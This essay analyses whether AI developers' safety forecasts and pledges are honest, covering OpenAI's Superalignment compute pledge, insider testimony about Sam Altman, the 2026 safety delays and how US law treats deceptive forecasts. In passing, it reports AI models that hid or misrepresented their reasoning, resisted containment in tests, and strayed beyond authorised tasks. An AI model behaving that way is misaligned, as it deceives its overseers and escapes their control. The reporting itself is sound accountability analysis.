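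Even this test isn't conclusive, because the prospect of a fine can make a sincere manager think harder. Evidence on how sincere people respond to being checked is limited. Checking made no difference to the students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment, but the retiring executives were less biased under stronger monitoring. This suggests that some of the executives' optimism was deliberate, though the students faced no penalty and had no analysts to advise them, which could also explain the difference. A draft of the AI developer's schedule from before the regulator's announcement would show whether anyone had already written down April.

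## Do internal records and spending match the public forecast?

The best evidence of a forecaster's honesty is a record of what they expected when they made the forecast. A late result, a poor base rate and a strong incentive are all compatible with a sincere mistake. But if a developer announces that work will finish in July while its internal schedule has it ending the following April, someone at the company expected the later date.

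Spending can reveal an expectation that nobody wrote down. Suppose the safeguard in the hypothetical case needs 60 engineer-months of work. Ten engineers could finish it in the announced 6 months, but four would need 15. If the developer assigns only four engineers in the week it announces a July completion date, its budget implies completion the following April.

Each kind of record can also have an innocent explanation:

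| Record from January | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule that ends in April of the next year | Somebody expected 15 months | It was a worst-case plan, or the executive never saw it |
| An engineer's warning to the executive that July is impossible | The executive had a reason to doubt July | Other engineers disagreed, and the executive trusted them |
| Funding for four engineers instead of ten | The work could not finish by July | The developer planned to add the other six in February |

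The date of a record also matters. A warning that reached the executive in March can't show that the January announcement was insincere, although the developer had a reason to correct the announcement from then on. Records can also clear a forecaster if the schedule, the staffing and the engineers' emails all pointed to July.

### What OpenAI pledged in 2023

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the resources behind one safety goal. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this goal. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

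The plan depended on that compute because OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. Before relying on this researcher, the team would search for problematic behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to check that the team's methods caught them.

OpenAI called the four-year goal "incredibly ambitious" and "not guaranteed to succeed", but also wrote that the company was optimistic, which makes the date a goal with a vague forecast attached. The 20% of compute, by contrast, was a commitment that OpenAI could keep by its own decision, since it controls its own chips.

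The goal had a loose test of success, which required a solution to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. The compute pledge had no such test, and the announcement did not specify how much compute the company had secured or when the team would receive its share.

### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

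Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

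One source said that nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible meanings. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation later put the team's actual share at 1–2% of the company's compute. Whether that broke the pledge in the first year depends on which meaning was right:

| Meaning of the pledge | Share owed in the first year | How 1–2% compares |
|---|---|---|
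| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | 5–10% of what OpenAI owed |
| 5% in each of the four years | 5% | 20–40% of what OpenAI owed |
| 1–2% for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | On schedule |

The figures in the table are for the case where OpenAI's total compute had not changed since July 2023. If it had doubled, 2% of the new total would have been 4% of the July 2023 amount, still far below 20%.

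The last meaning is hard to reconcile with the announcement, since a team can't do three years of research on compute that arrives in the fourth, but the wording didn't rule it out. If someone at OpenAI wrote a year-by-year allocation in July 2023, it would show which meaning the company intended. If no one did, the company promised a fifth of its compute without working out what that involved.

The New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz draws on hundreds of pages of previously undisclosed internal documents, according to Tech Brew. *OpenAI #16*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes it at length. The figure of 1–2% comes from four people who worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher added that most of the team's compute was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that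 made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The investigation also reports a remark that comes close to direct evidence of belief. When Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic. She was in a position to know. But there are at least three ways to take the remark:

- OpenAI's leaders knew in July 2023 that they would not provide 20%.
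- Murati privately thought so in July 2023, while Altman or others sincerely expected to provide it.
- Murati concluded it later, after seeing how many chips the company's products needed.

Only the first would make the pledge a deliberate deception by the company's leadership. Murati also had a reason to exaggerate, since she wanted Leike to drop the subject. A June 2023 message from her calling the 20% unrealistic would be much stronger evidence than a remark made after the shortage began.

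### OpenAI's replies

In May 2024, OpenAI's leaders did not directly answer the claim about 20%. Kahn reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike for his work in their reply and said they needed to "keep elevating" safety work as models advanced. They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation.

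An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the company after the New Yorker article appeared. He wrote that OpenAI still had an alignment team, that he was on it, and that it was one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the reply on his blog, accepted that OpenAI does a lot of alignment work, but thought most of it was useful for present systems and not a serious strategy for superintelligence.

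If roon is right, OpenAI may still keep its promise as worded. It pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had in July 2023 on superintelligence alignment over four years, and it expected many teams to contribute. If the company now has ten times as much compute, the pledged amount is only 2% of its present total, and a large alignment programme could easily use that much before July 2027. OpenAI could show whether it kept the promise by publishing the figures, but the original team would still not have had the compute when it needed it.

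### Testing the explanations for the date and the compute

The evidence on the Superalignment pledge's four-year goal supports a different conclusion from the evidence on its compute commitment, although people usually discuss the pledge as one promise.

| Explanation | Four-year goal | 20% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Fits well | Possible, if executives misjudged how many chips products would need |
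| Changed plan | Fits the team's end after ten months | Fits only in part, because the team never had close to 20% |
| Strategic misrepresentation | No direct evidence | Some evidence, mainly Murati's reported remark |

Leike and Sutskever signed the announcement, and both acted as if they believed in the goal. Sutskever made the problem his main research focus, and Leike led the team with him. The day after the announcement, AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He seems to have believed the promise of compute. This doesn't show that four years was a reasonable estimate, but the two researchers had little to gain by devoting their careers to a deadline they thought impossible.

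The four-year goal was also a forecast, and it assumed the team would get the planned compute. If the team received a tenth of that compute or less, missing the July 2027 deadline would not show that the 2023 estimate was wrong. But anyone at OpenAI who knew about the refusals and still told outsiders to expect a solution by July 2027 would have been making an unsupported forecast.

OpenAI's later plans suggest its expectations have changed. The 2023 plan required an automated alignment researcher well before July 2027, to leave time to use it. In October 2025, Altman gave 2028 as the date for a "legitimate AI researcher". These may be different systems, and an alignment researcher could come sooner than a general one. But anyone who by October 2025 expected the general one only in 2028 should probably have thought the original goal fairly unlikely to be met.

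The planning fallacy explains the compute shortage less well than it would explain a late solution, because executives can decide how many chips a team gets but not when it makes a scientific discovery. They may still have been too optimistic about what the company could spare, but that would more easily explain a team getting 12% instead of 20% than one getting 1–2%.

The explanation that OpenAI changed its plan depends partly on when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the person best able to argue for its budget. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. These accounts could both be true if the team was already short of compute and the shortage then worsened. But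 a change of plan in November can't explain why the team was so far below 20% before then, unless the company had always meant to provide most of the compute later.

The pledge also helped OpenAI before the company had delivered anything, though a sincere promise would have brought the same benefit. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, and Leike told the New Yorker that the 20% was "a pretty effective retention tool". The magazine estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

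On this evidence, the people who set the four-year goal were probably honestly optimistic, but the compute pledge looks unsupported. The team had no agreed way to calculate its share of compute, and a senior executive reportedly called the commitment unrealistic. Calling the pledge strategic misrepresentation would require showing that someone who approved the announcement already expected OpenAI not to provide the compute.

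### False statements about the present

Former colleagues have also accused Altman of making false statements inside the company. Several testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes their testimony.

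Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, said the following year that all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). At the trial she described a pattern of behaviour related to his "honesty and candor". Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, but said he did so to try to save the company. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Bensinger and Babu, 2026).

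Altman rejects the accusation of dishonesty, at least in general terms. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so".

General judgements of someone's character are a reason to check their forecasts, but they don't show what the person expected on a particular date. Specific statements are more useful, especially when somebody could have checked them on the day:

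| Statement or omission | Kind | Evidence against it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board | Claim about the present | Murati's testimony | The lawyers' messages |
| Safety teams had been "looped in" on Altman's plan for a vast chip company | Claim about the present | A message that Leike sent him | A record of who was consulted |
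| Altman didn't tell the board about a release in India without a required safety review | Omission | Former insiders' accounts | The board's briefing papers |
| 20% of compute for superintelligence alignment | Commitment | Accounts from people close to the team | Allocation records since July 2023 |
| Core problems solved by July 2027 | Goal with a forecast | Not yet due | Private estimates from 2023 |

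Altman's statement about the lawyers is the clearest example. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal team had approved bypassing the board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If the lawyers had not approved this, the statement was false when he made it, but Altman might have misunderstood them. To show that he lied, an investigator would need something like an email, sent before he spoke to Murati, in which the lawyers told him that the model required a review.

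Omissions are harder to judge because the speaker may not have thought the matter important. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. The New Yorker reports that Altman did not mention an early release in India during many hours of briefing the board of directors, and that a director learned of it from an employee. This is good evidence that the directors lacked information they needed, but weaker evidence that Altman meant to hide it.

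Some courtroom statements assume facts and are not evidence of them. Musk's lawyer asked an expert on non-profit boards to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. The expert said that a board could not accept such conduct. As Piedmont Exedra explains, his role was to give an opinion on what the facts would mean if Musk's side proved them. A reader who saw only his answer might think he had confirmed the allegations.

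Sutskever said under oath that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her account with several of the others involved. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. An investigator should therefore treat the memo and Murati's testimony on these matters as closer to one source than to two.

Leaks and lawsuits provide a selective set of records. Sutskever compiled his memo for directors who were considering whether to dismiss Altman. Amodei, whose private notes are another of the New Yorker's main sources, now runs a rival company. Employees rarely leak a message reporting that a project is on schedule. Twenty alarming messages would be much stronger evidence if they came from a file of 50 than from a file of 50,000.

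The accusations against Altman, even if all true, would matter more for the compute pledge than for the four-year goal. He and other executives controlled the chips, while Leike and Sutskever, who both later criticised the company's leadership, wrote the announcement.

### What employees doubt in private

Reports of private doubts are now much more common, and they concern Anthropic as well as OpenAI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests, and some appeared to hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought these problems could be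 fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The article contains no safety forecast to compare these doubts with. If an executive had promised in the same week that those models would be safe to release by March, the doubts would be a reason to ask what the executive had heard. The companies' public statements were fairly close to the private ones. Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman had drawn attention to his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development.

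OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might hold back even when this was costly. Neither reply is a denial, so the companies' spokespeople and worried employees seem to disagree more about whether executives will put safety ahead of profit than about how hard the problem is.

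Mills reports that researchers have no technical solution for controlling their most advanced models, eight months before July 2027, the deadline OpenAI set in 2023 for solving the core problems of aligning superintelligence. If that is correct, those problems are probably not close to solved. But this is weak evidence of what Leike and Sutskever believed in 2023.

People inside a company also disagree. Suppose that of 100 people working on a safeguard, 30 think July is impossible, 50 think it likely and 20 have no opinion. A reporter could easily find two dozen doubters, and a spokesperson could find twice as many believers. Whether the forecast was honest depends on whether the person who announced July had heard the doubts, and why that person set them aside. The employees who told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks may even have been describing sincere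 executives, since people who are out of touch can be badly wrong without lying.

### Judging belief by what it costs

A costly action may reveal a private estimate that outsiders can't see. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe what they were saying. For example, an executive who gains $500,000 by announcing that a safeguard will be ready in July might agree to give up a $1 million bonus if it isn't.

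| Executive's private chance of meeting July | Expected loss of bonus | Expected profit from announcing July |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% | $900,000 | −$400,000 |

Only the executive who believes the July date would accept these terms. If the bonus at risk were $100,000, both executives would accept, so their answers would not help us tell which one believes it.

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Malmendier and Tate used a similar idea to measure executives' sincerity. They studied chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. These executives held options to buy company shares at a fixed price. Their salaries and reputations already depended on the company, so a cautious executive would have used profitable options fairly early and put the money elsewhere. For one measure, Malmendier and Tate identified executives who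 kept options with five years left to run even though the share price had risen by at least 67%. For another, they identified executives who kept an option until its final year.

Such executives risked their own money on their optimism, which suggests they believed it. On average, they did no better by waiting than they would have by investing in the stock market as a whole, so they probably weren't acting on inside knowledge that the shares would rise further. Malmendier and Tate therefore classed them as overconfident. An executive who praised the company's prospects in public while selling as many shares as possible would look less sincere, though people also sell shares to buy houses or spread their risk.

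Shareholdings are a poor measure of whether executives believe the date they forecast for a safeguard. An executive at an AI developer might expect the safeguard to be nine months late and still keep every share, because investors may care little about the delay. To show belief in the date, an action has to cost more if the safeguard is late. For example, a developer could agree not to sell a model until the safeguard was running, so that each month of delay cost it a month of sales.

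### The delays of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time for safety reasons. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, concerned an earlier stage:

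| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company delayed | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model |
| Stated reason | The model fell short in alignment tests | More time to secure model weights and improve alignment |
| Length | No release of this model; a later one followed in November | At least six weeks |
| Can outsiders confirm it? | Yes, that no release took place in October | Hardly, because training starts in private |

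OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it meant giving up sales of a nearly finished product. The October plan also implied a safety forecast that the model would be well enough aligned by then. When this forecast proved wrong, OpenAI accepted the lost sales instead of exposing the public to the risk, which is evidence that its release standard has some effect on its decisions. But the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers would dislike both faults, so a company that cared only about revenue might have shelved it too.

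Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model, but it did not withdraw a model or postpone a public release date. If it shortened a later stage of development, the new model could still come out when the company had originally intended. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, which Amodei said was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay also did not mean that Anthropic had missed a safety goal, since its roadmap did not make the start of pretraining depend on one.

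The six-week delay could still weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that the delay is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over a rival were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Two weeks could matter at a company that uses its own models for much of its research, but it is a small sacrifice compared with stopping.

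Both measures also benefit Anthropic's reputation. Amodei presents them as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wants legislators to adopt, so he clearly intended people to notice. A company that attracts staff and customers through its reputation for safety recovers some of the cost. Suppose the six-week delay cost Anthropic $500 million. It would still be a strong signal if the publicity was worth $100 million, but if the publicity was worth $600 million, a company that cared nothing about safety would have made the same choice. Outsiders don't know how much the delay cost or how much the publicity was worth.

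The timing makes the cost harder to judge. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. An article published five days later reported that its spokesperson had mentioned a pretraining delay to Mills, and Amodei's essay followed on 30 November. Announcing the delay before the sale might have lowered the price investors would pay, which would have made the announcement a more costly signal. But Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay too late to announce it before the sale. Knowing the date of that decision would help.

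January will provide a better test, since Anthropic may extend the delay. By then it will already have received the publicity from the first announcement, while another six weeks would cost at least as much as the first. If the security work is unfinished and Anthropic waits, it will have followed its stated standard when doing so brings less praise. Unannounced delays would be even more revealing, since a company can't have made them to impress the public, but only people with access to its internal records could find them.

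## When does the law treat a wrong forecast as deceptive?

US law has no single test for a deceptive forecast. Investors who sue over a missed date may have to prove that an executive knew the date was wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that sincerely believed its date but had no good reason for believing it. Under California's AI safety law, a developer escapes liability for a misleading statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable in making it. Courts and regulators can demand internal schedules and emails that outsiders rarely see.

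### Forecasts to investors

Shareholders who sue a company for fraud generally have to show that it made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that it did so knowingly or recklessly. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue over forecasts by creating a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which include a company's plans for its products. The safe harbour blocks a private lawsuit if either of these is true:

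- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the result different.
- The shareholders can't prove that the person who made the forecast, or the executive who approved it, actually knew it was false or misleading.

Suppose the developer is listed on a stock exchange and tells investors in January that its safeguard will be ready in July, but an engineer's schedule shows the work ending the following April. If no executive has seen the schedule, the second condition protects the company. If an executive has seen it, the first condition may still protect the company, because the federal appeals court that covers California treats the two conditions as alternatives. A company can therefore escape liability even for strategic misrepresentation if its warnings are specific enough.

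The warnings themselves have to be honest. The same appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 over warnings that said something might happen when, the shareholders alleged, it already had. "We may run into delays" would be a poor warning if the safeguard was already three months behind schedule.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission can still act. It also doesn't cover companies that are not yet subject to public reporting rules, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is for an initial public offering, so forecasts in it fall outside the safe harbour. Judges may still accept specific warnings as a defence for those forecasts, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Now that Anthropic's shares are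 trading, a forecast it gives investors with suitable warnings could qualify for the safe harbour, even if the same sentence in the prospectus would not have.

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a misleading prospectus without proving intent, so companies have good reason to phrase uncertain claims as opinions. The Supreme Court considered how far this phrasing protects them in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks.

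The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan's example was a company that announces "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. A company would not usually have to disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed.

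"We believe the safeguard will be ready in July" is also an opinion. If the executive privately expects April, the statement is false. If the executive believes July but nobody has drawn up a schedule, it may be misleading, because investors would probably assume that a schedule exists. One sceptical engineer would not make the statement misleading, but a unanimous warning from the team might.

Some claims, which lawyers call puffery, are too vague to sue over. "Safety is our highest priority" is a typical example. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders over the company's statements about self-driving. The judge treated predictions of when the technology would arrive as forecasts protected by the safe harbour, and some of the praise for it as puffery.

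Tesla's customers got further, under different laws. One of their main complaints was that Tesla had said its cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. In May 2024 another judge in the same court let fraud claims about the hardware go ahead, and in August 2025 she allowed groups of California buyers to sue together. Neither ruling decided whether Tesla had misled anyone. But the customers could point to a claim about the present, which a court can compare with the car as sold, while a prediction that the cars would drive themselves next year is much harder to prove false when someone makes it.

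### Forecasts to customers

Under its 1983 policy, the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the cost of obtaining the evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate.

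In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle. The FTC did not need to show that anyone at DoNotPay doubted the claim.

An unsupported forecast can be deceptive for the same reason. Suppose a hospital buys the hypothetical developer's model in January because the developer has advertised a safeguard for July. If the executive chose July only because a rival had announced August, the developer had no reasonable basis for the date, even if the executive sincerely believed it. The FTC developed its rule mainly for claims about products already on sale, so it is less clear what evidence the agency would require for a future date. If the developer's engineers estimate a 40% chance of July, advertising that estimate could lower the developer's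 risk and would be more useful to the hospital.

### California's rule for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) prohibits companies that train the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such a statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their own safety frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

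This exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so it would not apply to a manager who sincerely but unreasonably believes an absurd date. The law took effect only in January 2026, and courts have had little chance to decide when a forecast counts as false or misleading.

The law also covers only safeguards against catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would therefore probably apply to a forecast date for a filter against biological weapons, but it would not apply to one for parental controls.

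Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. The good-faith exception for statements doesn't cover this duty, so a developer that promises to test every model and then skips a test can't defend itself by showing that the promise was sincere. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules give developers a reason to write "our goal is July" instead of "we will finish by July", because missing a goal is probably not a failure to comply.

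Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The developer in the earlier example gained $2 million for each month it took off a date, so a single penalty would be less than what it gained by exaggerating by one month.

### How the tests treat each explanation

A developer's legal position depends on why it missed the date and who heard the forecast. The table assumes that the date mattered to the audience and that any developer that changed its plan had good grounds for the original date.

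| Explanation | Investors, where the safe harbour applies | Opinion in a prospectus for a first share sale | FTC | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Changed plan | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive only if the developer keeps advertising the old date | Deceptive only if it keeps repeating the old date |
| Honest optimism | Not deceptive | Usually not deceptive | Depends on the grounds | Depends on the grounds |
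| Self-deception | Not deceptive | Deceptive if the developer left out important contrary evidence | Depends on the grounds | Depends on the grounds |
| Unsupported forecast | Liable only if the speaker knew it was wrong | Deceptive if investors would assume it had grounds | Deceptive | Probably deceptive |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Liable unless specific warnings protect it | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

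A developer can therefore lose a case over a forecast in one forum and win a case over the same forecast in another. An FTC finding that a developer deceived its customers doesn't prove that an executive lied, because the FTC may have shown only that the forecast had no reasonable basis. Similarly, a judge may dismiss a shareholder suit because the company's warnings were good enough, without deciding whether the forecast was honest.

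### Legal action against AI developers in 2026

The main legal disputes of autumn 2026 are mostly about present facts and past conduct, and none centres on a safeguard that arrived later than its developer forecast.

| Matter | Latest stage | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies | Demands for documents, sent 14 October | Past incidents and present safeguards |
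| Eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI | Complaint filed 14 October | Claims that ChatGPT is safe |
| Four non-profits' lawsuit against five AI developers | Complaint filed 12 November; no response or ruling a day later | Present conduct, and forecasts of catastrophe |
| Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI's Astra model | Public accusation, reported 14 September | Whether OpenAI followed its own framework |

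The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. On 14 October, the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

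A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with the companies' marketing materials, and planned to make top executives testify. This evidence would let it compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. If a company advertised in March that a safeguard was running, but its records show that the safeguard started in May, the FTC would have a false claim about the present and would not need to consider forecasts. It could also ask what any dates in the marketing were based on. But a subpoena is a way to collect evidence, and sending one does not show that either company broke the law.

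The eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. Curi reports that the states accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states' case may depend partly on how specific the company's claims were. "ChatGPT is safe" is close to puffery, but a court could check a claim that a particular control blocks particular material for users under 18.

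The non-profits' lawsuit is unusual because the plaintiffs agree with the defendants' gloomiest forecasts. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups ask a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing the most advanced AI. They quote warnings by the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", and write that "Defendants are not wrong". They also allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

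Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including using AI to improve AI and developing superintelligence. They use the companies' forecasts as evidence of what the companies knew, not to prove that a forecast was dishonest. A leader can sincerely put the chance of disaster at 25% and also sincerely believe that a safeguard will be ready in July. The suit may also lead developers that see their warnings quoted in a complaint to publish fewer of them, which would leave outsiders with less to compare with the developers' reassuring forecasts.

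The Midas Project, a watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times in 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which it gives each new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to its next three major releases (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September).

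OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had assessed Astra under the older framework and given it the highest rating for cyber risk. If the older assessments fully covered the new categories, OpenAI could argue that it had already done the required work. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

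Anyone can check whether OpenAI's system cards contain the tiers, so we can judge whether the company did what it had written without establishing what its executives believed. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers or could assign them privately. A watchdog can't settle that, and a court could do so only if the attorney general brought a case.

### How Anthropic worded its prospectus

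Anthropic's prospectus shows how a company words a forecast when investors can sue over it. The forecast concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can reach the threshold in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" AI to help double the pace at which its models improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what Anthropic published over 15 days:

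| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
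| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements can both be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the expected pace of research. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although it was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the system card's conclusion. He cites a METR report from a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

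A careful lawyer would want both changes to the prospectus. In the first amendment, Anthropic replaced a description of a possible failure with a description of one that had already happened. That distinction mattered in the Alphabet and Facebook cases. In the second, Anthropic removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The sentence would still have been consistent with the system card, but if Anthropic had kept it and left out its expectations for future models, investors could have argued under *Omnicare* that the company was hiding the basis of its opinion.

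Anthropic may also have changed the wording because its view had changed. METR's report came out between the two amendments, and Anthropic was still studying its own data. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted version, so a little new evidence could have been enough to change Anthropic's view. The filings don't show how much of the revision came from lawyers rather than researchers.

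The determination is partly a forecast, although Anthropic wrote it in the past tense. Zinner notes that the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A forecast that vague is very hard to prove wrong. Anthropic's reasons are also mostly private. It let METR see detailed evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Investors therefore can't check whether Anthropic had reasonable grounds for its conclusion.

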